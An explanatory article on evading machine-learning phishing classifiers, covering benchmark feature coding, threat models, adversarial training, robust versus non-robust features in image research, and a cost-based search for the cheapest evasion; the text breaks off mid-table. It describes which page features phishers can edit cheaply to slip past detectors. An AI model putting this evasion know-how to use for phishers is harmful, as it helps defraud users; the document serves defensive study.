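# Robust features and evasion attacks: the evidence from phishing classifiers

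## How does a phishing classifier work, and how is it evaded?

In phishing, a criminal puts up a web page that impersonates the page of a bank, shop or email provider, and collects the passwords or card numbers that visitors type into it. Browsers and email services protect their users partly with blocklists, which are lists of the addresses of known fraudulent pages, and partly with phishing classifiers. A phishing classifier is a program that measures properties of a page, called features, and computes from them whether the page is probably a fraud, so it can flag a page that nobody has reported yet. Classifiers exist largely because blocklists are slow to include new pages. *Large-Scale Automatic Classification of Phishing Pages* (Whittaker, Ryner and Nazif, 2010), which describes the classifier Google was running in 2009, reports that phishing pages lasted about three days on average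 and that most were gone in less than one. PhishTank, a site where volunteers check suspected pages by hand, took a median of more than ten hours to verify a page in March 2009 and more than fifty hours in June.

Phishers respond by altering their pages until a classifier lets them through. They can edit surface features, such as where a page's links point, within hours or days. Infrastructure features, such as the age of the page's domain or the number of people who visit it, take weeks or months to change, or depend on other parties. One possible defence is to build classifiers on features that are hard to edit, in the hope that they will still catch phishing pages altered to evade ordinary classifiers. This idea matters for machine learning in general, because classifiers with excellent test scores often fail when someone deliberately alters their inputs. Phishing is a convenient place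 to study that failure because the features have plain meanings and an attacker's edits require time and money.

### From a page to thirty numbers

Suppose a phisher copies the login page of Harrow Bank, a fictional bank, and puts the copy on a domain registered nine days ago. A feature extractor takes the page's address (URL) and its HTML, the code a browser uses to display the page, and turns them into numbers called features. It computes some features from the URL and some from the HTML, and looks up others in outside databases, such as the WHOIS register of domain owners.

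Researchers most often use the *Phishing Websites* benchmark, which Mohammad and McCluskey (2015) donated to the public dataset collection of the University of California, Irvine (UCI). It covers 11,055 sites, 4,898 phishing and 6,157 legitimate, gathered mainly from PhishTank, a similar archive called MillerSmiles, and Google searches. Each site has 30 features, coded −1 for a value typical of phishing, 0 for a neutral or merely suspicious one, and +1 for a value typical of legitimate sites. *Using network structure and community detection to discover important website features* (Negahdari Kia, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) lists the coding rules. Under those rules, eight of the Harrow Bank page's 30 features are coded as follows.

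| Feature | What the extractor finds | Rule | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric IP address in place of a domain name | None | Present: −1; absent: +1 | +1 |
| URL length | 68 characters | Under 54: +1; 54 to 75: 0; over 75: −1 | 0 |
| Hyphen in the domain name | Present | Present: −1; absent: +1 | −1 |
| Security certificate | HTTPS, but an issuer not on the trusted list | Trusted issuer and over a year old: +1; untrusted issuer: 0; otherwise: −1 | 0 |
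| Images and other objects loaded from other domains | 14 of 20 (70%) | Under 22%: +1; 22% to 61%: 0; over 61%: −1 | −1 |
| Links that lead to other domains or nowhere | 18 of 24 (75%) | Under 31%: +1; 31% to 67%: 0; over 67%: −1 | −1 |
| Age of domain | Nine days | Over six months: +1; otherwise: −1 | −1 |
| Rank by number of visitors | Unranked | Top 100,000: +1; lower: 0; unranked: −1 | −1 |

The values for links and images follow from how phishers work. Whittaker and colleagues explain that the links on a fake page have to function for the page to look real, so they often lead to the real bank, and that a phisher can load images from the bank's server instead of copying them to a page that will be gone in a day or two.

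The benchmark's makers chose the cut-offs by judgement, and the cut-offs have changed over time. An earlier 17-feature scheme, used in Mohammad, Thabtah and McCluskey (2014), *Predicting phishing websites based on self-structuring neural network*, counted a domain as legitimate only if it was more than two years old, and as phishing if it was less than one year old. An eight-month-old domain would get −1 under that scheme and +1 under the rules in the table. The meaning of the signs also varies between papers. *Explainable phishing website detection for secure and sustainable cyber infrastructure* describes the same benchmark with phishing labelled 1 and legitimate −1, so anyone comparing papers has to check which sign means phishing.

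The benchmark also dates from before most phishing sites used HTTPS, the encrypted connection that browsers used to mark with a padlock. Thaçi, Halili and colleagues (2024), in *NoPhish*, cite an industry estimate that about 80% of phishing sites use it. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), who use the benchmark in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, acknowledge that it omits modern signals such as a page's visual similarity to a known brand and the behaviour of its scripts. The benchmark's files also contain the coded values without the original pages, which seriously limits attack experiments because nobody can edit a site and run the extractor again.

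### From thirty numbers to a verdict

The classifier proper takes the feature values and returns a score. Google's 2009 system used logistic regression, which is among the simplest methods and shows the principle well. Each feature has a weight, which training has set. The classifier multiplies every value by its weight and adds up the results to get a number *L*, the logarithm of the odds that the page is phishing. It then converts *L* into a probability:

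score = *e*^*L* / (1 + *e*^*L*)

A score above 0.5 means that the page is more likely phishing than not.

A simplified classifier might use six of the features in the table, with made-up weights of 1.6 for links, 1.8 for the certificate, 0.9 for the hyphen, 0.7 for the visitor rank, 0.3 for domain age and 0.4 for the IP address, and a starting constant of −0.5. A feature value of −1 indicates phishing and adds the feature's weight to *L*, while a value of +1 subtracts it. For the Harrow Bank page, *L* = −0.5 + 1.6 + 0 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 2.6, which gives a score of 0.93, so the classifier flags the page.

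Other methods replace the weighted sum with a more complex calculation, such as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They still extract features from the page, compute a score from those features, and use the score to reach a verdict.

### Detection rate and false positive rate

Two numbers describe how well a classifier does. The detection rate, which many papers call recall or the true positive rate, is the share of phishing pages that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate pages that it flags by mistake. Neither means much alone, since a program that flagged every page would have a perfect detection rate. Raising the 0.5 cut-off makes the classifier flag fewer legitimate pages but miss more phishing pages.

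In one subset of the training data for *PHISHREV+* (2026), a phishing detector, 31.5% of 457 phishing addresses and 20.4% of 2,319 legitimate ones were longer than 63 characters. A classifier that flagged every address above that length would therefore have a detection rate of 31.5% and a false positive rate of 20.4%. It would raise about 144 correct alarms and 473 false ones. Although phishing addresses are more likely to be long, about three in four alarms would be wrong because the subset has about five times as many legitimate addresses.

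In practice the imbalance is far greater. Roughly 1% of the pages in Google's 2009 data were phishing, and Whittaker and colleagues calculated that their classifier needed a false positive rate of 0.1% for nine in ten of its alarms to be correct. Among 100,000 such pages, 1,000 are phishing. A classifier that detects 90% of them raises 900 correct alarms, and at a false positive rate of 0.1% it also raises 99 false ones. At a rate of 1%, it raises 990 false alarms, more than the number of correct ones. Google's pages came from spam and user reports, so they were already suspect. Phishing is presumably rarer in ordinary browsing, where the same false positive rate would make a larger share of the alarms false. Users who see too many false warnings learn to ignore all warnings.

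None of this shows up on the UCI benchmark, where 44% of the sites are phishing. With a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, almost 99% of a classifier's alarms there would be correct. A defence against evasion that raises the false positive rate by one percentage point looks nearly harmless on the benchmark but could be unusable in a browser.

### Evasion attacks and threat models

An evasion attack changes a phishing page so that an already trained classifier labels it legitimate, while the page still works as phishing. The requirement that the page still work rules out many changes. For example, a phisher who deletes the login form may well get past the classifier, but can no longer collect passwords.

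If the phisher in the example rearranges the page so that its link feature moves from −1 to +1, *L* falls by 3.2, to −0.6, and the score drops to 0.35. The Harrow Bank page then passes as legitimate, even though the phisher has not changed its nine-day-old domain. But this calculation uses the classifier's weights, which a real phisher would not normally have. Whether an attack is realistic depends on such assumptions, which researchers set out in a threat model covering the attacker's goals, knowledge, permitted changes and resources. They call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the classifier and black-box if the attacker knows nothing about it.

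In *Multi-SpacePhish*, Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2022) argue that real phishers fall between these extremes. Phishing is cheap, and most attempts fail. An evasive page stops being useful once it is blocklisted, and even an undetected page has to fool its visitor, so few phishers will spend much on studying one classifier. Their standard attacker has guessed some of the features, perhaps from published research, but knows nothing about the model or its training data. The attacker can change only the page itself and never finds out whether a change has worked.

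Allagan and colleagues assume a different attacker, though this one also knows roughly which features matter and has no access to weights, training data or scores. Every edit has a cost, and the total must stay within a budget. The attacker may only move features toward the legitimate end of the scale, by removing suspicious signs and never by adding reassuring ones. Allagan and colleagues call this a lower bound on what attackers can do, which is true of the edits. But they find the lowest-cost successful combination of edits by exhaustive search, which requires the classifier's verdict on one candidate after another, and they acknowledge that this assumes unlimited access to those verdicts. Evasion figures from this set-up and from Yuan and colleagues' set-up therefore measure different things, even though both papers describe an attacker with limited knowledge.

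### Where a change can enter

Yuan and colleagues also sort attacks by the place where the change enters the pipeline, and distinguish three.

Phishers can change their websites because they write the pages and choose the addresses. A change reaches the classifier only through the feature extractor, so it may have no effect if the extractor does not measure the property that was changed.

An attacker who has broken into the detector can alter the features during preprocessing, when the extractor computes them. In Yuan and colleagues' example, the detector records a URL length of 20 for a page whose URL has 40 characters. The system still checks the features for consistency, so their values must be ones that a real page could have.

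An attacker with still deeper access can overwrite the model's input after those checks, so the input can include values that no web page could have, such as a URL length of zero.

Changing the website is by far the easiest of the three, but many experiments alter feature values directly, and those on the UCI benchmark have to. The resulting values can fail to match any possible page. Some methods change each feature by a small fraction, but a feature coded −1, 0 or +1 cannot be 0.3. Some combinations of values are contradictory. The extractor takes both the existence of a domain record and the age of the domain from WHOIS, so a domain with no record cannot also be more than six months old. A single real edit also often changes several features at once. A phisher who hides a long address behind a link-shortening service improves the URL-length feature from −1 to +1 but worsens the shortened-link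 feature from +1 to −1. An experiment that changes only the length feature therefore tests an edit that the phisher cannot make with that service.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that it makes evaluations on feature values unreliable. Yuan and colleagues reply that the older experiments are valid for an attacker with write access to the detector, for instance on a compromised computer that runs it locally, because that attacker isn't limited to feature values that real pages could have. This is correct, but an intruder who can rewrite the detector's memory has better options than phishing. We can learn little from those results about a person with a copied login page and a cheap domain. For that person, a change to feature values is informative only if they could build a page that produces those values.

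### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training makes a classifier accurate on unmodified examples. The training program repeatedly runs the model on labeled pages, measures how far its outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Google retrained its classifier daily on about ten million recent pages. Frequent retraining helps the classifier detect new phishing tactics, but only after phishers have started using them.

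Adversarial training trains a model on examples altered to fool it. Before each update to the model, the training program searches for a change to the example, within a fixed limit, that makes the current model do as badly as possible. It then trains the model on the altered example with its original label, so an altered phishing page is still labelled phishing. The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of attacked examples that the model still classifies correctly, which is meaningful only for a specified attack and limit. Adversarial training also depends on the threat model, which determines the alterations used. If the simulated attacker edits only links, the model isn't trained against a phisher who replaces the certificate.

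## What makes a feature robust, and why does ordinary training ignore it?

In the Harrow Bank example, the page's links contributed more to the score than any other feature, and the phisher cancelled that contribution with one edit. The domain's age contributed little, but the phisher could not have changed it that day. How well a feature predicts and how well it withstands an attack are separate properties. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines both formally. The paper is about image classifiers, but its definitions don't depend on images.

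### Useful and robustly useful features

Let *x* be a page and *y* its label, +1 for phishing and −1 for legitimate. A feature *f* turns the page into a number. In this section +1 is a reading typical of phishing and −1 a reading typical of legitimate pages. That reverses the benchmark's coding but simplifies the algebra, because *y* · *f*(*x*) is then +1 when the feature agrees with the label and −1 when it disagrees. Writing E for the average over all pages, Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if, for some ρ above zero,

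E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ

and robustly useful if, for some γ above zero,

E[min over δ in Δ(*x*) of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ

Here Δ(*x*) is the set of changes that the attacker may make to page *x*, and δ is one of those changes. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, calls the left-hand side of the second condition "robust usefulness". The minimum is inside the average, so the attacker picks the most damaging change for each page separately. A useful feature is non-robust if its robust usefulness is negative, meaning that after the attack it points to the wrong label more often than to the right one.

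Whether a feature is robust depends on which changes Δ contains. Domain age is robust if Δ contains only the edits a phisher can make in a day, but not if it contains everything a phisher can do in a year, including registering a domain and waiting.

The loss is the measure of error that training reduces. Ilyas and colleagues illustrate ordinary training with a very simple loss, in which each feature *f*ᵢ has a weight *w*ᵢ and *b* is a constant:

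standard loss = −E[*y* · (*b* + Σ *w*ᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*))]

If half the pages are phishing, *b* drops out, and the average of the sum splits into a sum of averages:

standard loss = −Σ *w*ᵢ · E[*y* · *f*ᵢ(*x*)]

Each feature now enters only through its usefulness. Putting weight on a feature lowers the loss in proportion to how well the feature predicts on unmodified pages, and no term reflects how easily somebody could change it. Adversarial training replaces this with the average of the worst loss the attacker can cause on each page:

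adversarial loss = E[max over δ in Δ(*x*) of loss(*x* + δ, *y*)]

If the attacker can edit the features separately and all weights are positive, this splits up in the same way, with robust usefulness in place of usefulness. Weight on a non-robust feature then raises the loss. Most real classifiers use losses that do not separate so neatly, but ordinary training has the same defect with all of them. Unmodified pages contain no information about what an attacker could change, so training cannot distinguish a feature that takes a minute to edit from an equally accurate one that takes six months.

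### A worked example

Suppose that half of all pages are phishing and that a classifier uses four features. One is a surface feature, such as where the links point, and agrees with the label 90% of the time. The other three are infrastructure features, say domain age, visitor rank and certificate age, and each agrees 75% of the time. These rates hold for both phishing and legitimate pages, and within each class the features err independently. The phisher can set the surface feature to either value but cannot change the other three, and nobody alters legitimate pages.

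The surface feature has a usefulness of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.8, and each infrastructure feature has a usefulness of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Under attack, the surface feature is wrong on every phishing page, so *y* · *f* is −1 on those pages, while it still averages 0.8 on legitimate pages. The surface feature's robust usefulness is therefore (−1 + 0.8) / 2 = −0.1. The infrastructure features keep their 0.5, so the most useful of the four features is the only non-robust one.

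For independent features, the most accurate classifier weights each one by the logarithm of its odds of being right. The surface feature gets ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20, and each infrastructure feature gets ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. The classifier adds up the weighted readings and flags the page if the total is above zero. Since the surface feature counts exactly twice as much as each of the others, there are two cases to work out:

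- When the surface feature is right, the classifier errs only if all three infrastructure features are wrong, which has a probability of (1/4)³ = 1/64.
- When the surface feature is wrong, the classifier is right only if all three infrastructure features are right, which has a probability of (3/4)³ = 27/64.

Its accuracy is 0.9 × 63/64 + 0.1 × 27/64 = 92.8%. Because the example treats the two kinds of page symmetrically, the detection rate is also 92.8% and the false positive rate is 7.2%. Once phishers flip the surface feature, the 27/64 case applies to every phishing page, so the detection rate drops to 42.2%.

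A majority vote of the three infrastructure features is right if at least two of them are, which has a probability of 3 × (3/4)² × (1/4) + (3/4)³ = 54/64, or 84.4%. The attack does not change this figure, but the vote's false positive rate is 15.6%, more than double that of the standard classifier.

Another option is to keep all four features and lower the cut-off, so that the classifier flags any page with a total above −2. This also restores the detection rate under attack, but it causes many more false alarms than the vote does.

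| Classifier | Detection rate, unmodified pages | Detection rate, surface feature flipped | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four features, cut-off at 0 | 92.8% | 42.2% | 7.2% |
| Four features, cut-off at −2 | 98.4% | 84.4% | 24.1% |
| Majority vote of infrastructure features | 84.4% | 84.4% | 15.6% |

No use of the surface feature can help against this attacker. If the classifier flags any combination of infrastructure readings under only one value of the surface feature, phishers will choose the other value and evade detection, while some legitimate pages will still be flagged. If it flags the combination under both values, the surface feature makes no difference.

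That argument assumes that every phisher makes the edit. If fewer than one in six do, the standard classifier still detects more phishing pages than the vote, and it raises fewer false alarms whatever the share. The independence assumption also overstates the vote's accuracy. A new domain usually has few visitors and a new certificate, so these three features partly measure the same thing. If they always agreed, the vote would be right only 75% of the time.

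The surface feature loses all its weight here because the phisher can reverse it completely. When an attacker can only nudge a feature, adversarial training reduces its weight by degrees. Ilyas and colleagues work this out for two classes whose features follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same covariance matrix Σ. If the features are independent, the best standard classifier weights each by its mean divided by its variance, so a feature with a tiny variance can carry great weight even if its mean is small. Adversarial training leaves the means alone and replaces Σ with

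½Σ + (1/λ)*I* + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

where *I* is the identity matrix and λ falls as the attacker's limit grows. At 1/λ = 0.1, a variance of 0.01 becomes about 0.14, and the feature's weight falls to about a fourteenth of what it was. A variance of 1 becomes 1.19, and that feature keeps 84% of its weight. Adversarial training thus treats the finely measured feature as if it were much noisier than it is in the data.

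### Separating the two kinds of feature in images

A phishing researcher has a list of features and some idea of how hard each is to edit. An image classifier learns its own features from pixels, so Ilyas and colleagues had to test indirectly whether useful non-robust features exist in real data. Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships. They scaled pixel values from 0 to 1 and set a limit, ε, on the size of the attacker's change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. At ε = 0.5, a change of the maximum size, spread evenly over an image, moves each colour value by about two of its 255 steps, which is practically invisible.

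In the first experiment, the researchers filtered the training images so that only robust features would predict the labels. They treated the activations in the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network as its features. For each training image, they started from another image chosen at random and altered it over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activations as the original. They gave the new image the original's label. Anything left over from the random starting image had no systematic relation to that label. They then trained a new network on the filtered images in the ordinary way and tested it on ordinary photographs. As a control, they repeated the filtering with a standard network.

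| Training | Unmodified images | Attack, ε = 0.25 | Attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images filtered with a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images filtered with an adversarially trained network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

A network trained without attacks therefore classified nearly half the images correctly at the smaller limit, compared with one in twenty for an ordinary network. This is good evidence that the training data contribute to the vulnerability. But the filter came from adversarial training, so the experiment offers no way to avoid that training, and much of the filter's robustness did not carry over to the new network. In phishing, a developer can use knowledge of registration dates and hosting arrangements in place of the filter, and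 can remove a feature by deleting its column from the data.

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues assigned each training image a new class, altered the image within ε = 0.5 until a standard network classified it as that class, and gave it the new label. To a person, the images look mislabelled. For example, a photograph labelled as a ship may still look like a cat. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unmodified, correctly labelled photographs. When they had chosen the new classes at random, its accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing.

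In the random version, the alterations might have leaked a little robust information about the new class, which the network could have learned from. A stricter version relabelled every image in a class as the next class in the list, so every altered cat had the same wrong label. Recognisably cat-like features then predicted the wrong class, and a network that relied on them would do worse than chance on the real test. The network trained on this version scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from patterns that people cannot see but that real photographs of the new class also contain.

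The result also holds for medical images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random version of the experiment on five sets of them. Networks trained only on the mislabelled images reached 59.2% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unmodified images, as it did on CIFAR-10. On the tissue slides, it reached 76.1%, compared with 88.6% for ordinary training.

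### Does every attack exploit a useful feature?

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that attacks can also succeed without changing any useful feature. He attacked one network while requiring that ten others, trained on the same data from different random starts, still classify the image correctly. A change to something that really indicates the target class should affect those ten as well. With each pixel value allowed to change by up to 8/255, his attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network in the same way only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. When he repeated the mislabelled-image experiment with his own altered images, the new network scored 2.5% on the real test, against 23.7% with standard ones, so his images evidently contained nothing about the new class that a network could learn.

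He also built a problem with no non-robust features to exploit. The images were all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and one label in ten was wrong. A simple rule would withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. He trained a large network until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 examples, including those with wrong labels. A change of 0.01 was then enough to alter its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels, a form of overfitting.

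In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered this and several other comments. They replied to Nakkiran that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing the bugs would leave the examples that do come from such features in place. They also pointed out that a new network learned nothing from his non-transferable examples, which fits their view that attacks transfer between networks because the networks have learned the same non-robust features. I think this reply is sound, but it gives up the stronger reading of the original title, that no adversarial examples are bugs.

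Nakkiran raises an objection that is harder to answer: the definition is vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust twin with the same value on all natural data. In phishing, the twin of "the domain is under six months old" might be "the domain is under six months old and the page does not contain a certain nonsense word". No real page contains the word, so both features are equally useful, but a phisher with a new domain can make the second false by adding the word. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition admits such constructions, but argue that a network relying on them could not have passed the mislabelled-image test. The test is therefore better evidence than the definition alone would allow. In practice, applying the definition only to the fixed list of features that a phishing classifier uses excludes invented twins.

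Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether non-robust features should be called useful. They filtered images with standard and adversarially trained networks, as in the first CIFAR-10 experiment, and trained new networks on them by four methods. One method was ordinary training on labels. The other three used the images alone and trained networks to match altered copies of the same picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with natural images. In the worst of the four methods, robust features kept 79% of that accuracy on CIFAR-10 and non-robust features kept 31%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger collection, the figures were 67% and 13%.

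Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. This matters much more for teaching networks general representations of images than for defending a classifier that learns from labels, where the shortcuts work and an attacker can exploit them. The description also doesn't fit phishing, where the best surface features, such as where the links point, have an obvious meaning.

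Their second finding is that networks trained on the robust features, in the form of the filtered images, had little robustness under AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks. With pixel changes of up to 4/255, accuracy was 0.2% for the method that matches altered copies and 2.7% for the one that fills in patches. Training on labels gave 18.9% at the original limit of ε = 0.5, not far below the 21.9% in the table above, so the original figure was roughly right. The disagreement is over how to interpret the large gap between that figure and the 70.9% for adversarial training. Li and colleagues infer that robust features are not enough to make a model robust and that the model has weaknesses of its own.

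Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested that inference in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* by measuring which kind of weakness each successful attack had exploited. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and compared the copies' output before and after the attack. If the output shifted as much as it does between two real images of different classes, the attack had changed features present in the data. If it barely moved, the attack had exploited a flaw specific to the attacked network, which they call an adversarial bug.

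Both kinds were common, and their proportions depended on the size of the change. In a standard CIFAR-10 network, at a limit of 1/255 per pixel, 64.3% of successful attacks shifted the copies' output by less than a tenth of the normal distance between classes. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. After small random crops, rotations and colour changes like those used in training, the attacked network classified 85.7% of the bugs correctly, while standard attacks still worked 95.1% of the time. Another training method, which seeks weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss, removed most of the bugs but left the non-robust features just as easy to manipulate.

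Crawford and colleagues then repeated the filtering experiment and found the same gap. At 8/255, adversarial training gave 61.6% accuracy, while ordinary training on filtered images gave 2.0%. If bugs had caused the gap, most successful attacks on the network trained on filtered images should have been bugs, but fewer than one in ten were. The network had again learned non-robust features, from images that were supposed to contain none. Their explanation is that a dataset does not determine how a network will measure the contents of its images. For example, a network trained on images with a clear outline of a dog can still learn to detect some fine detail of the fur.

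*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, by Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), supports this. They trained networks on mislabelled images in which only non-robust features were useful, then tested them on images filtered to contain only robust ones. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than guessing, which scores 10% on CIFAR-10. They scored between 21% and 23% on CIFAR-10 images filtered with adversarially trained networks, and between 11% and 14% when trained on a stricter version of the training set. The effect is small, but it suggests that some non-robust features are small parts of meaningful patterns, like a cat's whiskers, and can't be cleanly removed from an image.

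Phishing features come as separate columns, which gives defenders an advantage that image researchers lack. If a classifier uses only columns that the phisher cannot change, evasion is impossible, however badly the classifier has overfitted. The advantage shrinks if the classifier also uses columns the phisher can change. It could then have the kind of blind spot Nakkiran describes, where an edit works because of an accident of training and would fail against another classifier with the same features.

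### Many features on the same neurons

A more recent explanation is superposition, in which a layer of a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern of values across many neurons. Here, "feature" means a property that the network has learned to represent, not a measurement that an extractor supplies. The patterns overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. On natural inputs, few features are active at once and these errors stay small. An attacker can change many features together so that the errors add up. For example, if fifty features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.2 raises the target by 1.

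Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples and perhaps the main one. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer in the data, the networks packed in more of them and became more vulnerable. Adversarial training instead reduced the packing. The theory also offers another explanation for the mislabelled-image experiment, which is that the alterations activate combinations of individually useful features, so a new network can learn from them.

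The evidence is less direct in ResNet18, a real image network. Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition there, so they had to infer it from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that try to break activations down into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. That inference is open to doubt because, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), an autoencoder can reconstruct activations without identifying the features behind them.

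Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the clearest causal test. Their small networks had to decide which of several classes had the most evidence, and the researchers could calculate from the overlaps between features which attack should work best. A standard search found attacks that closely matched the calculation, with a similarity of at least 0.92 on a scale where random directions score 0. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Attacks transferred between networks in 98% of cases when correlations in the data had forced the networks to arrange their features in the same way, and in 5% of cases otherwise.

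On this account, a feature's robustness depends partly on the network. The same feature could be robust in a network that stores it separately and fragile in one where it overlaps with others. Ilyas and colleagues instead attribute vulnerability to the data. The two views are compatible if, as Stevinson and colleagues say, superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tries to explain why adversarial training reduces superposition. Elimadi built artificial data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which stood for non-robust features, and trained small networks to reconstruct them. Adversarial training discarded exactly the 70 weak features at all four settings he tried, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those settings. A network that keeps fewer features needs to overlap them less, which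 would explain the reduction in superposition. But the strong features were thirty times the size of the weak ones, and Elimadi scaled the attack to the size of the whole input, so it could easily swamp the weak ones. The result follows almost directly from that design, and it may not apply to classifiers because the networks were trained only to reconstruct features.

Superposition can explain at most part of the problem for phishing classifiers that use a short list of measured features. The classifier in the worked example has four inputs, four weights and no hidden neurons, so superposition cannot occur in it. It still loses more than half its detections when phishers flip one feature.

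### Three meanings of a stable feature

Security researchers often recommend "stable" features, and the word can mean three different things. The formal definitions help to keep them apart.

A feature may be stable because it is costly to edit. In the formula for robust usefulness, Δ then contains every combination of edits whose total cost is within the attacker's budget. Infrastructure features are stable against a phisher with little time or money, but stop being stable as the budget grows. Allagan and colleagues measure this kind of stability with the minimal evasion cost, the lowest total cost of edits that makes a detected phishing page pass as legitimate. This cost depends on both the page and the classifier, so a feature that is costly to edit does not raise it if the phisher can evade the classifier by editing less costly ones.

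A feature may also be conserved, meaning that no attacker can remove it without breaking the attack, whatever the budget. Δ then contains every edit that leaves the page working as phishing. The password field is conserved for phishing that collects typed passwords, but domain age is not, because a fake login page works just as well on a ten-year-old domain. A conserved feature is not necessarily useful, since a classifier that flagged every password field would also flag the login pages of real banks. The best-known successes with conserved features come from malicious PDF files, where some features that an attack needs are rare in harmless documents.

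The third meaning is that a feature is stable, which means E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] stays high on pages collected months or years later. Stability depends on the pages E averages over, not on Δ. A feature can stop being predictive without anybody attacking a particular classifier. HTTPS, for example, lost most of its value as a sign of a legitimate site once most phishing sites used it too. A feature can also be easy to edit and still remain predictive for years because phishers have had no reason to edit it.

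Features that withstand attacks are sometimes more reliable under other changes too. Mouton and colleagues tested their medical networks on images degraded by blur, noise, compression and changes of contrast. Adversarial training gave better results in four of the five collections, but not in the fifth, the pneumonia X-rays. Accuracy on degraded retinal scans rose from 27.7% to 60.9%, and on tissue slides from 24.9% to 45.8%. The distortions were artificial, though, and Mouton and colleagues note that they did not test on independently collected data. Drift in phishing pages differs from these distortions because phishers cause some of it deliberately, and only tests on later pages can show which features survive it.

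## How little does it take to evade a standard phishing classifier?

For most phishing pages, one or two edits that a phisher can make within days are enough to evade a standard classifier. This is the main result of Allagan and colleagues, who computed the minimal evasion cost of 300 phishing pages against four standard classifiers trained on the UCI benchmark. The result depends on the cost they assign to each edit and assumes that the attacker can test any number of versions of a page.

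### What each edit costs

The phisher starts with a page that the classifier detects and changes the page's feature values until the classifier labels it legitimate. A feature at −1 can go to 0 or +1, a feature at 0 can go to +1, and a feature at +1 stays at +1. The table gives the cost of each change, and the total cost of an attack is the sum of these costs.

| Group | Examples | −1 to 0 | −1 to +1 | 0 to +1 | Time needed |
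|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Links, certificate, hyphen in the domain name | 1 | 2 | 1 | Hours to days |
| Intermediate | Length of domain registration, listing in Google's index | 3 | 6 | 3 | Days to weeks |
| Infrastructure | Domain age, visitor rank, DNS record | 4 | 8 | 4 | Weeks to months |

The units measure time and effort rather than money. A phisher can complete a one-unit change within a day, while a four-unit change needs several weeks of outside activity, such as building up visitors. To justify this scale, Allagan and colleagues cite measurements by Oest and colleagues, who found that the median phishing campaign lasted under 21 hours and that 95% ended within 72 hours, too soon for a new domain to age.

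A second, "strict" schedule has the same costs, but the phisher cannot change any infrastructure feature to +1. Both schedules have a total budget of 18, enough for nine complete surface edits.

### Searching for the cheapest evasion

Allagan and colleagues find the minimal evasion cost with a uniform-cost search. The search keeps a list of altered versions of the page, sorted by total cost. At each step it removes the lowest-cost version from the list and runs the classifier on it. If the classifier labels that version legitimate, the search stops and returns its cost. Otherwise the search generates every version that differs by one more allowed edit and adds those within the budget to the list. If the list runs out, the page has no evasion within the budget.

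Suppose a small classifier uses three features of the Harrow Bank page. Links have a value of −1 and a weight of 1.6, the certificate has a value of 0 and a weight of 1.8, and domain age has a value of −1 and a weight of 0.3. The classifier computes *L* as in the first Harrow Bank example, but without a starting constant, and flags the page if *L* is above zero. Here *L* = 1.6 + 0 + 0.3 = 1.9.

The search first tests the unaltered page, which the classifier labels as phishing, and lists the possible first edits. It then tests the two versions with an edit cost of 1. Both still score just above zero, so the search adds the versions that can be made from them to the list, including the one that combines the two edits. The next version it tests has an edit cost of 2, and the classifier no longer labels it as phishing.

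| Edits | Total cost | *L* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.9 | Phishing |
| Certificate from 0 to +1 | 1 | 0.1 | Phishing |
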